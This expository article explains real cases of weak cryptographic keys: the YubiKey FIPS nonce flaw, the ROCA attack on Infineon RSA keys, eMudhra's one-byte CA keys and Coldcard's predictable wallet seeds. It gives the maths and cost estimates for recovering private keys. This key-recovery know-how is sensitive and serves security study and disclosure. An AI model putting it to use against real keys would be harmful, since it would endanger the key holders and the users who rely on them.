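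A similar weakness appeared more recently in phones. *DROIDCCT* (2026) reports 94 weak keys among 505 million RSA keys from Android devices. Some came from one version of StrongBox, Android's system for keeping keys in separate secure hardware, on phones with Google's Tensor chip and outdated firmware. Tests for repeating bit patterns in the primes found most of the weak keys. The same study found no weak keys among 526 million elliptic-curve keys, but weak elliptic-curve keys are harder to detect. An RSA public key is the product of its two primes, so a pattern in a prime can be exploited directly. Elliptic-curve arithmetic hides most patterns in the private key, and an examiner usually has to guess the key itself to find them.

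### YubiKeys and the leftovers of a self-test

A YubiKey is a small USB device that holds keys for logging in and signing. Yubico sells a FIPS series for customers, such as government agencies, that need certified hardware. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (June 2019) disclosed that two firmware versions in this series, 4.4.2 and 4.4.4, used partly predictable values for the first operations after each power-up. Yubico had found the fault itself that March and knew of no attacks.

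The predictable data came from the certification tests. FIPS 140-2 requires a device to test its cryptographic functions at every power-up using known-answer tests, in which the device runs an algorithm on a fixed input and compares the result with a stored answer. Mozilla's *VE 09*, which reproduces the official test requirements, lists random number generation among the functions to test this way. Such a test can't use fresh random values, because the answer would differ each time.

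The YubiKey's applications took random values from a buffer, a small area of memory. After the self-tests, the buffer still held some predictable data from those tests. Applications used up that data before the device refilled the buffer with proper random output. The generator worked correctly, so its health tests could not detect the problem.

Yubico does not name the test that left the data behind, but a security policy for the device (Yubico, 2019) lists two plausible candidates. They are the known-answer test of the DRBG and a test of ECDSA signing, which needs a fixed "random" number to produce a known signature. In either case, a test that FIPS 140 required made the device less secure. Yubico's other products did not have the fault. In the Taiwanese case, by contrast, the weak cards were the ones running without their FIPS protections.

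The damage depended on what the user did first after plugging in the token:

| First operation after power-up | Predictable bits |
| --- | --- |
| Generating an RSA key | Up to 80 of at least 2,048 |
| Generating an elliptic-curve key | Up to 80 of at least 256 |
| Signing with ECDSA | Up to 80 of the 256 in the one-time number |
| Elliptic-curve encryption | 16 of 256 or 384 |
| Resetting the master key for website logins | 80 of 256 |

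Knowing 80 bits hardly helps an attacker against RSA, because Coppersmith's method needs about half the bits of one prime, or 512 bits for a 2048-bit key. It weakens a 256-bit elliptic-curve key more. If the known bits are consecutive, the best general attack on the remaining 176 would take about 2^88 steps instead of 2^128. That is still a huge computation, but a state is much closer to being able to do it than an ordinary criminal is.

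One of the smaller faults affected administrator authentication rather than keys. Administrators prove that they may manage the token by answering a 64-bit challenge that should be random, but after power-up all 64 bits could be predictable. An attacker with malicious software on the user's computer could record one valid answer and replay it later, which would let them overwrite the user's keys but not read them.

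### How a few signatures reveal a good key

The signatures were the most serious problem. Let k be the one-time number in an ECDSA signature, often called a nonce, d the private key, h the hash of the message and n the size of the group of points that the curve's base point G generates. The signer computes the point kG, takes a number r from its first coordinate, and then computes

s = (h + dr)/k mod n.

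The signature is the pair (r, s). Everyone can see r, s and h, so the only unknowns are d and k. Rearranging the equation shows why a leaked k gives away the private key:

d = (sk − h)/r mod n.

Two signatures with the same k are just as bad, because subtracting one equation from the other reveals k.

Partial knowledge of k is also enough to recover the key d if the attacker has several signatures. On a 256-bit curve, each signature gives the attacker one equation, worth about 256 bits of information, but adds a new unknown k. If k is completely random, its 256 unknown bits cancel that gain. If 80 bits of k are predictable, only 176 are unknown, so each signature provides about 80 bits of information about d. Three signatures give 240 bits, which is slightly too few, and four give 320, more than the 256 needed to determine d.

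This count shows that the answer is determined, and Breitner and Heninger, in *Biased Nonce Sense*, show that computing it is practical with lattice reduction, which Coppersmith's method also uses. On a 256-bit curve, they recovered the private key from three signatures with 170-bit nonces 95% of the time, and from four signatures with 190-bit nonces every time. The YubiKey's 176 unknown bits fall between these, so four signatures should be enough. This assumes that the predictable bits are all at one end of the nonce, which Yubico does not specify. An attacker who knew that these bits were always the same, but did not know their value, could cancel them out by using one extra signature.

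Such attacks have worked on real keys. Breitner and Heninger searched the nearly one billion signatures in the Bitcoin blockchain and computed 302 private keys from short or partly repeated nonces.

A user could generate a perfect elliptic-curve key on another machine, import it into the YubiKey, and still expose it by signing. Only the first operation after power-up was at risk, but many people plug in a token specifically to sign or log in. Someone who did this every morning could produce enough weak signatures in a week to expose the key.

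The attacker must still obtain those signatures. This is easy if the user signs software or PDF files for publication. It is harder for website logins, where the attacker would have to break or bypass the encrypted connection. The token also uses a separate key for each site, so the attacker would gain access to only one site, and would usually need the user's password too.

The timing of the YubiKey's fault could be worse for an AI chip, because the H100 signs with its permanent identity key at start-up, when the YubiKey's random values were weakest. If a chip had a similar fault and used random nonces, its host could restart it a few times and collect the signatures. With 80 predictable bits and a 384-bit key, five signatures would be enough to recover the key, by the same count. The variant of ECDSA that needs no random nonce would avoid this, and Breitner and Heninger point out that it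 would have prevented every attack in their paper.

### The recall

Yubico had to replace the affected tokens because their firmware cannot be updated. Tokens with the corrected firmware, version 4.4.5, were available from 30 April 2019, about six weeks after the discovery. By the time of the public advisory on 13 June, Yubico estimated that most of the affected tokens had been replaced or were being replaced.

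Replacing the certificate took longer. NIST's *Certificate #3204* (2018), which covered the faulty firmware, is now marked "Revoked" because of a security flaw. The repaired firmware was a new version and needed its own validation, which came only on 3 September, as NIST's *Certificate #3517* (2019) records. Yubico's advisory describes the old certificate as revoked and the new one as still in progress. So for a time, customers who needed certified tokens had no version with a valid certificate.

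## ROCA: RSA primes with too few possibilities

In October 2017, researchers announced an attack called ROCA ("Return of Coppersmith's Attack") that could compute the private key for many RSA keys from Infineon chips using only the public key. The flaw was in Infineon's software, not the chips' random number generator. The software put random bits into a formula that can produce only a tiny share of all primes, so even a perfect generator would have led to weak keys.

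The pattern of failures fits this explanation. On Taiwan's unprotected cards, the hardware seems to have failed only some of the time, and the attacks broke only a minority of keys. Infineon's flaw, by contrast, affected every RSA key that a chip generated with the vulnerable software, according to *Public disclosure*, the announcement by CRoCS, the Czech university group that led the work. The group had noticed the bias while comparing millions of keys from different cards and programs.

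### Why Infineon took a shortcut

Joye and Paillier estimate in *Prime Number Generation and RSA Keys* that a chip testing random odd numbers needs about 355 attempts on average to find a 1024-bit prime. Each test is slow because it raises one huge number to the power of another, and the chip wastes many tests on numbers divisible by 3, 5 or another small prime. If it tests only numbers that aren't divisible by any of the first ten primes, the average falls to about 112 attempts. For 2048-bit keys, Infineon's software excluded numbers divisible by any prime up to 701, which by the same formula cuts the average to about 60.

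Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* confirms that speed was the motive. The company called its algorithm "Fast Prime" and used it where a device had little time to generate a key. Infineon says the idea dates from 2000 and was first used about ten years later, "after thorough reviews". Developers could choose a slower algorithm instead. Infineon says it used a slower one for the endorsement keys it put into its TPMs at the factory, but those TPMs used Fast Prime for the RSA keys they generated themselves.

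A chip can safely skip numbers with small factors if it uses a suitable method, such as the one Joye and Paillier published in 2006. Let M be a product of many small primes. The chip picks a random number u that shares no factor with M, adds a random multiple of M, and tests whether the result is prime. If it is not, the chip multiplies u by a fixed constant, replaces u with the remainder after dividing by M, and tries again. If the constant also shares no factor with M, none of the small primes can divide any candidate.

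Infineon changed one step, by the simplified comparison that Nemec, Sýs and colleagues, in *Factorization of widely used RSA moduli*, give in their slides. Its software did not start from a random u. It always started from 65537 and multiplied by 65537, so every prime had the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M),

where "mod M" means the remainder on division by M. Only the whole numbers k and a differ between primes for keys of the same length. M is the product of the first n primes, and n depends on the key length. For a 2048-bit key, n is 126 and the last prime in the product is 701. (65537 is also the most common public exponent in RSA, but it has a different job here.) Nemec and colleagues inferred this formula from private keys that they had exported from the cards.

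### How much entropy was left

All the randomness in such a prime comes from k and a. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits and M has 219, which leaves 37 bits for k. The powers of 65537 start to repeat after about 2^62 steps, so a adds at most 62 bits. The prime therefore has at most 99 bits of entropy instead of 256. In a 2048-bit key, k has 53 bits and a has 256, which makes about 309 bits out of 1,024.

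The same calculation works for the other common key lengths:

| Key length | Last prime in M | Bits in M | Bits from k | Bits from a | Entropy of one prime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 167 | 219 | 37 | 62 | 99 of 256 |
| 1,024 | 353 | 475 | 37 | 135 | 172 of 512 |
| 2,048 | 701 | 971 | 53 | 256 | 309 of 1,024 |
| 3,072 | 701 | 971 | 565 | 256 | 821 of 1,536 |
| 4,096 | 1,427 | 1,962 | 86 | 435 | 521 of 2,048 |

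These figures are upper limits, because they count every value that the formula can produce, including those that aren't prime. (A randomly chosen prime also has slightly less entropy than its length suggests, for the same reason.)

The attack works because the attacker knows the formula, which fixes most of the prime once the attacker has guessed *a*. Otherwise, 309 bits of entropy would be more than enough, since nobody can try 2^309 primes, or even 2^99. The gcd method that broke many of the Taiwanese keys would also find nothing, because two Infineon keys would practically never share a prime.

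### A small example

The loss is easy to see with M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Because 65537 = 312 × 210 + 17, the powers of 65537 leave the same remainders on division by 210 as the powers of 17. Starting from 17^1, these are

17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109, 173, 1,

and then the list repeats. A prime larger than 7 can leave any of 48 remainders on division by 210, but a prime built by this formula can leave only these 12.

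The number is so low because the same power of 17 determines all three remainders. The remainders of successive powers repeat every 2 steps on division by 3, every 4 on division by 5, and every 6 on division by 7. All three therefore repeat together every 12 steps, the least common multiple of 2, 4 and 6. If the chip had chosen the three remainders independently, it would have had 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 combinations. With 126 primes instead of four, the same effect leaves about 2^256 remainders out of roughly 2^967.

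The serious mistake was to drop the random starting point; a different constant would hardly have helped. Bernstein and Lange (2017) point out in *Reconstructing ROCA* that no number has more than 12 different powers modulo 210. For the M that Infineon used with 2048-bit keys, the best constant would have given only about three times as many remainders as 65537, judging by figures Joye and Paillier give for a slightly larger M.

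### The fingerprint

For example, p = 79 and q = 83 are both on the list, as 17^2 and 17^3 (with k = 0). Their product is N = 6557 = 31 × 210 + 47, and 47 is also on the list, as 17^5. The product's remainder is always on the list, because multiplying two powers of 17 adds their exponents. Anyone can therefore check a public key for the flaw without knowing p or q, by testing whether N leaves a remainder on the list.

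With M = 210, the test is unreliable because 12 of the 48 possible remainders pass, so about one in four ordinary keys would pass by accident. For example, the earlier toy key 3233 = 61 × 53 leaves a remainder of 83, which is on the list, although neither 61 nor 53 is. The other toy key, 4331 = 61 × 71, leaves 131 and correctly fails.

The real test uses the 219-bit M from 512-bit keys, which works for every key length because it divides all the larger values of M. About 2^62 of the 2^216 possible remainders are powers of 65537, so a randomly generated key passes with a probability of about 2^−154. A list of 2^62 entries is too long to search, so the test tries to calculate the exponent c for which 65537^c and N leave the same remainder. This is a discrete logarithm problem, which is usually very hard to solve. Here it takes microseconds, because the length of the cycle is a product of primes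 no larger than 83, and the computer can solve a small problem for each prime and combine the answers.

Nemec and colleagues ran the test on 3 million keys from the vulnerable library and 1 million from OpenSSL. It flagged all of the vulnerable keys and none of the OpenSSL keys. A million keys can show only that false alarms are rarer than a few in a million, so the figure of 2^−154 comes from a calculation. The test would miss keys from a library that made the same mistake with a constant other than 65537.

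A simpler check looks at each small prime separately. An Infineon key always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, and 1, 10 or 26 when divided by 37. This check is weaker than the full one, although Nemec and colleagues treat the two as equivalent in their slides. In the toy example, the powers of 17 cover every possible remainder for 3, 5 and 7 taken one at a time, so separate checks would pass all 48 remainders. For the real M, separate checks are still useful because enough of the primes have restricted remainders.

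The fingerprint helps attackers as well as defenders, because someone with a large collection of public keys can identify the vulnerable ones in moments and try to factor only those.

### Completing a prime from its remainder

To factor a key, the attacker first guesses the remainder that p leaves on division by M. The attacker can then calculate the rest of p with Coppersmith's method, which finds small solutions to equations that are otherwise too hard to solve.

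Take N = 732,443, a 20-bit number that is the product of two 10-bit primes. Suppose the attacker guesses that p leaves 79 on division by 210. Then p = 210x + 79 for some unknown x. A 10-bit number is at most 1,023, so x is at most 4. Here the attacker could simply try all five values, but in a real 2048-bit key, x has at least 53 bits. Coppersmith's method avoids the search by finding a polynomial with small coefficients whose value at the right x must be a multiple of p. In this case, one such polynomial is

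g(x) = 9x² − 44x + 32.

To see why p must divide g(x), write y for 210x + 79 and multiply g(x) by 210²:

44,100·g(x) = 9y² − 10,662y + 3N.

At the correct x, y equals p. Then p divides every term on the right-hand side, including the last, because N is a multiple of p. Since p doesn't divide 44,100, it must divide g(x).

But for any whole number x from 0 to 4, g(x) lies between −20 and 32, while p is at least 512. The only multiple of p in that range is 0, so g(x) must be 0. The solutions of this quadratic equation are 4 and 8/9. Only 4 is a whole number, so p = 210 × 4 + 79 = 919 and q = 732,443/919 = 797.

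The hard part is finding g. The attack starts with several polynomials whose values at the right x are all multiples of p, and uses lattice reduction to efficiently add and subtract them so that the large coefficients nearly cancel out. For a 2048-bit key, it combines 13 polynomials at a time, built so that their values at the right x are all divisible by a power of p. The result then only has to be smaller than that power, instead of smaller than p.

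The method works only if the attacker knows enough about p. Bernstein and Lange trace how this requirement fell. If M has at least half as many bits as N, finding p is easy. Hendrik Lenstra showed in 1984 that a third is enough, and Coppersmith, Howgrave-Graham and Nagaraj lowered the limit to about a quarter in 1998. For a 2048-bit key, a quarter is 512 bits. Infineon's M has 971, more than even Lenstra's result requires, so anyone who learned the remainder of p modulo M could easily find p. Nguyen (2024), in *Applications of LLL*, presents ROCA as a special case of finding small solutions to polynomial equations, a technique that Coppersmith published in 1996.

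### Making the number of guesses manageable

The attacker doesn't know the right remainder and has to try the powers of 65537 one after another. The public key halves this work. In the toy example, 732,443 leaves 173 on division by 210, and 173 is 17^11. The exponents of p and q must therefore add up to 11, or to 11 plus a multiple of 12. Either way, one of them lies between 6 and 11, so six guesses are enough to find either p or q.

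For a real 2048-bit key, half the cycle is still about 2^255 guesses, which is too many to try. But the attacker needs a modulus of just over 512 bits, and M is 971 bits long, so they can drop some of its small primes. If p is a power of 65537 modulo M, it is also a power of 65537 modulo any divisor M′ of M, but the cycle modulo M′ can be much shorter.

In the toy example, dropping the 7 leaves M′ = 30. The powers of 17 then repeat after 4 steps instead of 12, so two guesses are enough. But each guess takes more work, because x rises from 4 to 30 (919 = 30 × 30 + 19) and M′ is barely above the limit, which is about 29 for this N.

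Some primes are much better to drop than others. Nemec and colleagues give the example of 167 in the M for 512-bit keys. The powers of 65537 modulo 167 have a cycle length divisible by 83, and no other prime in that M has such a cycle. Removing 167 shortens M by only 7.4 bits but makes the cycle modulo M 83 times shorter. The researchers removed more primes in this way and then searched for improvements, a process needed only once for each key length. For 2048-bit keys, they kept 552 of M's 971 bits and cut the number of guesses from 2^255 to about 2^34.3, or 21 billion.

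### Time and cost

Nemec and colleagues estimated the total time by measuring the time per guess on one core of a 3 GHz Intel server processor and multiplying it by the number of guesses. Their prices assume a rented two-core Amazon machine at $0.10 an hour. All the totals are worst cases, and the average is half as much.

| Key length | Guesses with M | Guesses with M′ | Time per guess | Total on one core | Amazon price |
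| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 2^61 | 2^19 | 0.012 seconds | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 | 2^134 | 2^29 | 0.015 seconds | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 | 2^255 | 2^34 | 0.21 seconds | 140.8 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 | 2^255 | 2^99 | 19 minutes | 2.8 × 10^25 years | $8 × 10^27 |
| 4,096 | 2^434 | 2^55 | 1.1 seconds | 1.3 billion years | $366 billion |

The 140.8 years are less protection than they seem, because each guess is independent and any number of processors can share the work. In the worst case, a 2048-bit key takes about seven weeks with 1,000 cores and about a day with 50,000. An attacker who owned the hardware and used it on many keys would pay mainly for electricity, which the researchers put at no more than $944 per key, a trivial sum for a state. By comparison, *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Švenda, 2025) estimates that factoring a properly generated 2048-bit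 key would take about 6.4 × 10^15 processor-years.

The researchers tested the attack on randomly chosen 512-bit and 1024-bit keys. Doing the same for 2048-bit keys would have taken too much computation, so they generated 137,000 keys on a vulnerable card, exported the private keys to see how long each would take, and attacked the 24 easiest. Each attack finished within a week. The total time for a typical 2048-bit key is therefore an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one, because the number of guesses is known exactly and the time per guess hardly varies.

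### Two figures for 2,048 bits

The abstract of the paper by Nemec and colleagues gives a worst case of less than 100 CPU-years for factoring a 2048-bit key, but the detailed results list 140.8. CRoCS repeats both figures in its announcement without explaining the difference.

The two estimates most likely come from different machines. The 140.8 years are for one core of the university's cluster. On Amazon, the estimate was 45.98 years for a two-core machine, or about 92 core-years, which is close to the figure in the abstract. The number of guesses is the same in both cases, and clock speed can't explain the gap because Amazon's processor ran slightly slower. Infineon quotes an average of about 50 CPU-years, half the figure in the abstract.

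### Why 3,072 bits resist better than 4,096

Longer RSA keys are normally harder to factor, but the difficulty of factoring these keys rises and falls as key length increases. Infineon's software used the same 971-bit M for all key lengths from 1,984 to 3,936 bits. Within that range, the number of bits the attacker needs to know grows with the key length.

For a 3072-bit key, M′ must have at least 768 bits, a quarter of the key length. The attacker can therefore drop only about 200 bits of M, which reduces the number of guesses to 2^99 at best. Because M′ has to stay close to the 768-bit limit, the lattice reduction must combine 51 polynomials and takes 19 minutes per guess. For keys of 3,968 bits and above, the software used a larger M of 1,962 bits. A 4096-bit key requires only 1,024 bits in M′, so the attacker can drop far more primes and get down to 2^55 guesses of about a second each.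 The primes of the 4096-bit key also have less entropy, at 521 bits each compared with 821 for the 3072-bit key.

At 3,936 bits, just before the switch, a quarter of the key is 984 bits, which is longer than M, so the attack doesn't work. Keys are weakest just after a switch. CRoCS lists three ranges in which an attacker needs at most 1,000 CPU-years: 512 to 704 bits, 992 to 1,216, and 1,984 to 2,144. The standard lengths of 1,024 and 2,048 bits both fall within these ranges. A 1,280-bit key, which is an unusual length, would have been harder to break than a 2,048-bit key.

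### Faster attacks

The researchers published a tool for recognizing vulnerable keys on 16 October 2017 but held back the factoring method for about two weeks so that people could replace their keys first. Bernstein and Lange worked it out sooner. They read the tool's source code to see which remainders it looked for, then collected public keys with the fingerprint. These keys left only six different remainders when divided by 2 × 11 × 37 × 97 × 331. There would have been 72 if the restrictions for the individual primes had been independent. The smaller count suggested powers of a single number, and the six remainders were exactly the powers of 65537.

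Bernstein and Lange had the main ideas within a day and working software within a week, though neither was working on it full time. Their final version was 5–25% faster than the original attack, partly because of a hint from the original team that the primes fall in a narrower range than the two had assumed.

Bernstein and Lange also dismissed an estimate from the debate over Estonia's identity cards that breaking one card would cost €80,000. They wrote that the real cost was thousands of times lower, which would be tens of euros per key, but the software they had built was much too slow for that. Their "best guess" was that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier and had been using it quietly. They had no direct evidence of this, but it is plausible because a paper from August 2016 had already shown that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random, and Bernstein and Lange's own week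 of work shows that an attacker needed little else.

A master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *ROCA rünnaku optimiseerimine (CVE-2017-15361)*, achieved a larger speed-up, cutting the worst case for 2048-bit keys from 140.8 CPU-years to 35.2 for 90% of keys and 70.4 for the rest. In *Implementation of the ROCA attack (CVE-2017-15361)*, brunoproduit explains the speed-up using keys from one model of Infineon card. The exponent the attacker has to guess always had the same top bit, which halves the search, and it was usually even, which would halve it again for most keys. The true entropy of these primes is therefore slightly lower than the formula suggests. At Amazon's 2017 prices, the worst case for most keys would fall to about $10,000. The same pattern may not hold for every product that used the library.

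Kikuchi and Uchiyama (2019), in *A note on the prime factorization method by Nemec et al*, also implemented the attack independently and added notes on choosing its parameters. None of these improvements makes it practical to factor 4096-bit keys. The original attack would have to be more than a million times faster to factor one in 1,000 CPU-years. In his 2025 slides, Švenda, one of the discoverers, still gave 140 processor-years as the time needed to factor a 2048-bit key.

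### Elliptic-curve keys

CRoCS found no weakness in the elliptic-curve keys that the same library generated. Those private keys don't have to be prime, so Infineon had no slow search for primes to speed up. A device with the vulnerable library could hold a weak RSA key and a sound elliptic-curve key, even if the random bits for both came from the same generator.

According to Švenda, the security company NinjaLab discovered in 2024 that the library's elliptic-curve code leaks secret information through the chip's electromagnetic emissions. An attacker needs physical access to the device to exploit this leak, whereas ROCA requires only the public key.

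## Keys that bypassed a working generator: eMudhra and Coldcard

In 2026 two companies discovered that their customers relied on guessable keys, even though the hardware contained a working random number generator. The Indian certificate authority eMudhra made sound keys in an HSM but issued certificates for different keys. The private key for one of these certificates was the number 4. Coldcard, a device for storing Bitcoin, mistakenly used a simple software generator, and thieves took more than 1,700 bitcoin from its users.

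### The key ceremony

A CA normally creates its signing keys at a key ceremony. Several staff members follow a written script, usually in front of witnesses or a camera, so that nobody can secretly copy or replace a key. Once the HSM has generated a key pair, the staff export a certificate signing request, which contains the public key and a signature made with the matching private key. A CA higher in the chain uses the request to issue the certificate.

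eMudhra held such a ceremony on 30 April 2025. Some of its customers wanted their data to stay in a particular region, so eMudhra planned to copy the new keys to data centres in the United States and Europe. A private key should leave an HSM only in wrapped form, meaning that the HSM has encrypted it with another key. The HSM at the destination then unwraps the key and imports it. eMudhra added a rehearsal of this process to the ceremony, as an approved change to its usual procedure.

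Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes two explanations that eMudhra later gave of what went wrong. According to the more detailed one, an answer to Google, the script did the following for each key:

1. It generated a key pair in the HSM.
2. It wrapped the private key.
3. It unwrapped the key and imported it again.

Each CA then had two key objects with the same label. The staff knew about the duplicates but did not realize they contained different data. The originals were sound, but eMudhra issued the certificates for the re-imported objects, which were weak.

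eMudhra's earlier explanation differs slightly. It described the labels as similar, not identical, and blamed faulty code for creating a second, weaker set of keys inside the HSM. Both versions agree that the first keys were sound and that the staff used the wrong ones by mistake.

Neither version explains how a 384-bit number shrank to a single byte. Each weak private key is 47 bytes of zeros followed by one other byte, whose eight values are 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. These are spread between 0 and 255, as they would be if the script had kept one byte of each good key and lost the rest. This is a guess, but eMudhra could check it against the original keys if it still has them.

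Duplicate labels are a known hazard in PKCS #11, a common programming interface for HSMs, because two keys may share a label and a search by label can return either one. The interface also has a flag that is true only for keys that the device generated. If eMudhra's HSM supported this and the weak keys were imported, a script that checked the flag would have rejected them.

### Finding the key by trial

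An outsider can easily find a private key this small. As a small example, take the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with all arithmetic modulo 17, and the starting point G = (5, 1). Suppose a certificate contains the public key (3, 1). To find the private key, an examiner keeps adding G until the result matches:

- 1G = (5, 1)
- 2G = (6, 3)
- 3G = (10, 6)
- 4G = (3, 1)

The fourth point matches, so the private key is 4. The search would find any key on this curve, because there are only 18 to try. On the 384-bit curve that eMudhra used, the search can find only extremely small keys, but a one-byte key takes at most 255 steps. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) recovered all eight private keys from the public certificates in less than a second on a laptop.

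The usual checks could not have revealed the problem, because 4 is a permitted private key and 4G is its public key. If eMudhra had compared the public keys with the first 255 multiples of G before signing, it would have found all eight almost instantly. This test would almost never reject a good key, since a random 384-bit number has about a 2^−376 chance of being below 256.

However, this test would have missed a key with its one unpredictable byte at the front and zeros after it, which is just as weak. Comparing public keys would have caught both. An HSM outputs the public key when it generates a key pair, so the staff could have recorded it and compared it with the one in the signing request. This check would expose any mix-up between two keys, however strong they are. Comparing the public keys of the original and re-imported objects would also have shown that the rehearsal had failed.

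### Eighteen months in public view

In May 2025 Sectigo, another CA, cross-signed the eight keys by issuing a second set of certificates for the same public keys. Software that trusted Sectigo's root but not eMudhra's could then accept eMudhra's certificates. Anyone who worked out the private keys could also exploit this second chain of trust.

eMudhra had at least two chances to notice the weak keys in the first weeks. Mozilla records problems with CAs in public tickets on its Bugzilla site, under the name of the CA. One of these tickets, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), concerns 24 CA certificates that eMudhra created on the day of the ceremony and published three days after the deadline. The delay arose because an internal reviewer took longer than planned to check them against policy. The extra time evidently did not lead anyone to test the keys.

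The second chance came from six revocation lists that eMudhra had signed with the wrong private keys. Another ticket, also titled Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), shows that the lists belonged to the six weak CAs that could issue website certificates. eMudhra had signed them by hand on 29 May, using keys "from the issuing environment" that did not match the CAs' certificates. Those keys were quite possibly the sound originals. If so, eMudhra fixed the mistake by switching to the weak keys, and asking why each CA had two keys might have exposed the flaw 16 months earlier. The six faulty lists are attached to the ticket, so eMudhra could find out by checking their signatures against the original public keys.

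Sectigo had noticed the bad signatures and written to eMudhra on 3 June, but eMudhra's email filter quarantined the message. After a second message, eMudhra replaced the lists and began automatically checking the signature on each new one. Lists signed with the weak keys would pass this check, because the certificates contain the matching weak public keys.

eMudhra told the press that two independent audits also missed the flaw (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). CA auditors mainly check whether staff followed approved procedures, and the rehearsal was an approved change.

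### Blocking the certificates

*How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?* (shenetworks, 2026) reports that a researcher known as Wayne found the weak keys in an afternoon while "playing with some new toys". Wayne reported them to eMudhra, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla on Saturday 17 October 2026. Chrome blocked the eight certificates that evening, and Firefox blocked them a few hours later. eMudhra said it had revoked the certificates within 14 hours of the discovery.

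Mozilla announced the problem on 20 October and removed the affected eMudhra root from its list of trusted CAs. Google said Chrome would drop it too. Removing a root also affects websites with sound certificates. The ticket for the incident, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), links to complaints that Firefox could no longer load two Indian government sites, including one where small businesses register.

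On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global market for website certificates. Its chairman said the business brought in only 1% of revenue and partly blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that eight more CAs were revoked and that Microsoft withdrew its trust.

eMudhra found no evidence of misuse, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). This offers little reassurance, because a forger who has worked out the private key can sign certificates on any computer without leaving a trace at eMudhra. The evidence for Chrome users is better. Chrome accepts a website certificate only if it comes with proof of entry in public transparency logs, and no website certificate from these CAs ever appeared there.

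Helme points out that most non-browser software, including curl, Python, Java and Git, checks neither the transparency logs nor revocation by default. These programs often download and install updates, so a forged certificate could let an attacker run malicious code. Two of the eight CAs could also issue certificates for signing software, which Chrome's transparency rule doesn't cover. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that outdated software might keep trusting the weak keys, because eMudhra's original certificates don't expire until April 2040.

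India's IT ministry said it was investigating and accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering". But the government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that attackers could impersonate websites and make malware look as if it came from a trusted publisher.

eMudhra has promised the browser makers a full root-cause report. By 30 October it had also hired KPMG as an outside reviewer, according to Webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). Mozilla's ticket was still open on 10 November. eMudhra called its first assessment preliminary, so the explanation of how the keys became weak may still change.

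### How Coldcard came to use the wrong generator

Coinkite's Coldcard is a device that keeps Bitcoin keys off the internet. During setup, it generates a random number called a seed, from which it derives all the wallet's private keys. The owner backs up the seed by writing it down as a list of words. Anyone who guesses the seed can spend the owner's bitcoin.

Coinkite meant to generate seeds only with the hardware generator in the device's main chip. Its *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) explains how a March 2021 firmware change prevented this. Coinkite wanted to use the same elliptic-curve code as Bitcoin's main software, so it added a library called libNgU and moved seed generation into it.

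libNgU got its random numbers by calling a function named rng_get(). Coinkite's code for the hardware generator did not provide a function that libNgU could find under that name, but MicroPython, the programming language that Coldcard's firmware runs on, did. MicroPython's version used Yasmarang, a simple software generator unsuitable for cryptography. When Coinkite built the firmware, its tools linked libNgU to this version without warning.

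libNgU contained a safeguard that should have stopped the build if the hardware generator was unavailable. It looked at a setting called MICROPY_HW_ENABLE_RNG, but tested only whether the setting existed, not whether it was on. Coinkite had set it to 0 in the belief that this would remove both of MicroPython's generators, hardware and software. The setting existed, so the build went ahead. And because the value was 0, MicroPython included its software generator.

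### How many seeds were possible

Yasmarang starts from part of the chip's serial number and a few timer readings, and collects no entropy after that. Anyone who knows those values, and how many random numbers the device has already drawn, can calculate the seed. *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, an analysis by engineers at the payments company Block, calculates how many starting states are possible.

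On the older Mk2 and Mk3 models, one timer can have 80,000 values. The device also reads the time of day in seconds and a fraction of a second, which has 86,400 × 256 possible values. Together these give about 1.8 trillion combinations, or 40.7 bits, if the attacker knows the serial number and nothing about the timers. Coinkite estimates about 40 bits. But Block suspects that the clock readings on these models are always the same after a cold start, which would leave only the 80,000 timer values, or 16.3 bits.

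The newer Mk4, Mk5 and Q models mix in data from two additional security chips. The firmware takes 40 bytes from these chips, hashes them and keeps four bytes of the result, so they contribute at most 32 bits.

| Model | Coinkite's estimate | Block: attacker knows the timers | Block: timers unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mk2 and Mk3 | About 40 bits | 0 bits | At most 40.7 bits |
| Mk4, Mk5 and Q | About 72 bits | At most 32 bits | At most 73.3 bits |

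Coinkite aimed for 128 bits. It puts the newer models at 72 bits, close to Block's upper limit, which Block calculated as if the timer readings were independent. The readings are related, and an attacker can study their usual values on another Coldcard, so the real security is probably lower. The attacker can test a guess by deriving the wallet's addresses and looking them up in the public record of Bitcoin transactions.

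### Losses and repair

On 30 July 2026, thieves moved 1,082.65 bitcoin, worth about $70 million, from 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes (ThaiCERT, *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft*, 2026). By 10 August, Fortune (2026) put the losses at at least $100 million. Whale Alert's *Coldcard firmware flaw led to weak Bitcoin wallet seeds* (2026) gives a total of about 1,779 bitcoin from more than 8,600 addresses as of November.

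Coinkite's first advisory, published the same day as the thefts, covered only the Mk3. Block told Coinkite that it had found otherwise, and Coinkite later included the newer models. According to Bitcoin Optech's (2026) summary of the advisory, Mk4 and Mk5 firmware before version 5.6.0 and Q firmware before 1.5.0Q created weak seeds. For the older models, Coinkite's list of affected versions starts at 4.0.1, but Block traced the flaw to 4.0.0. Owners who generated a seed with 4.0.0 would be wise to replace it too.

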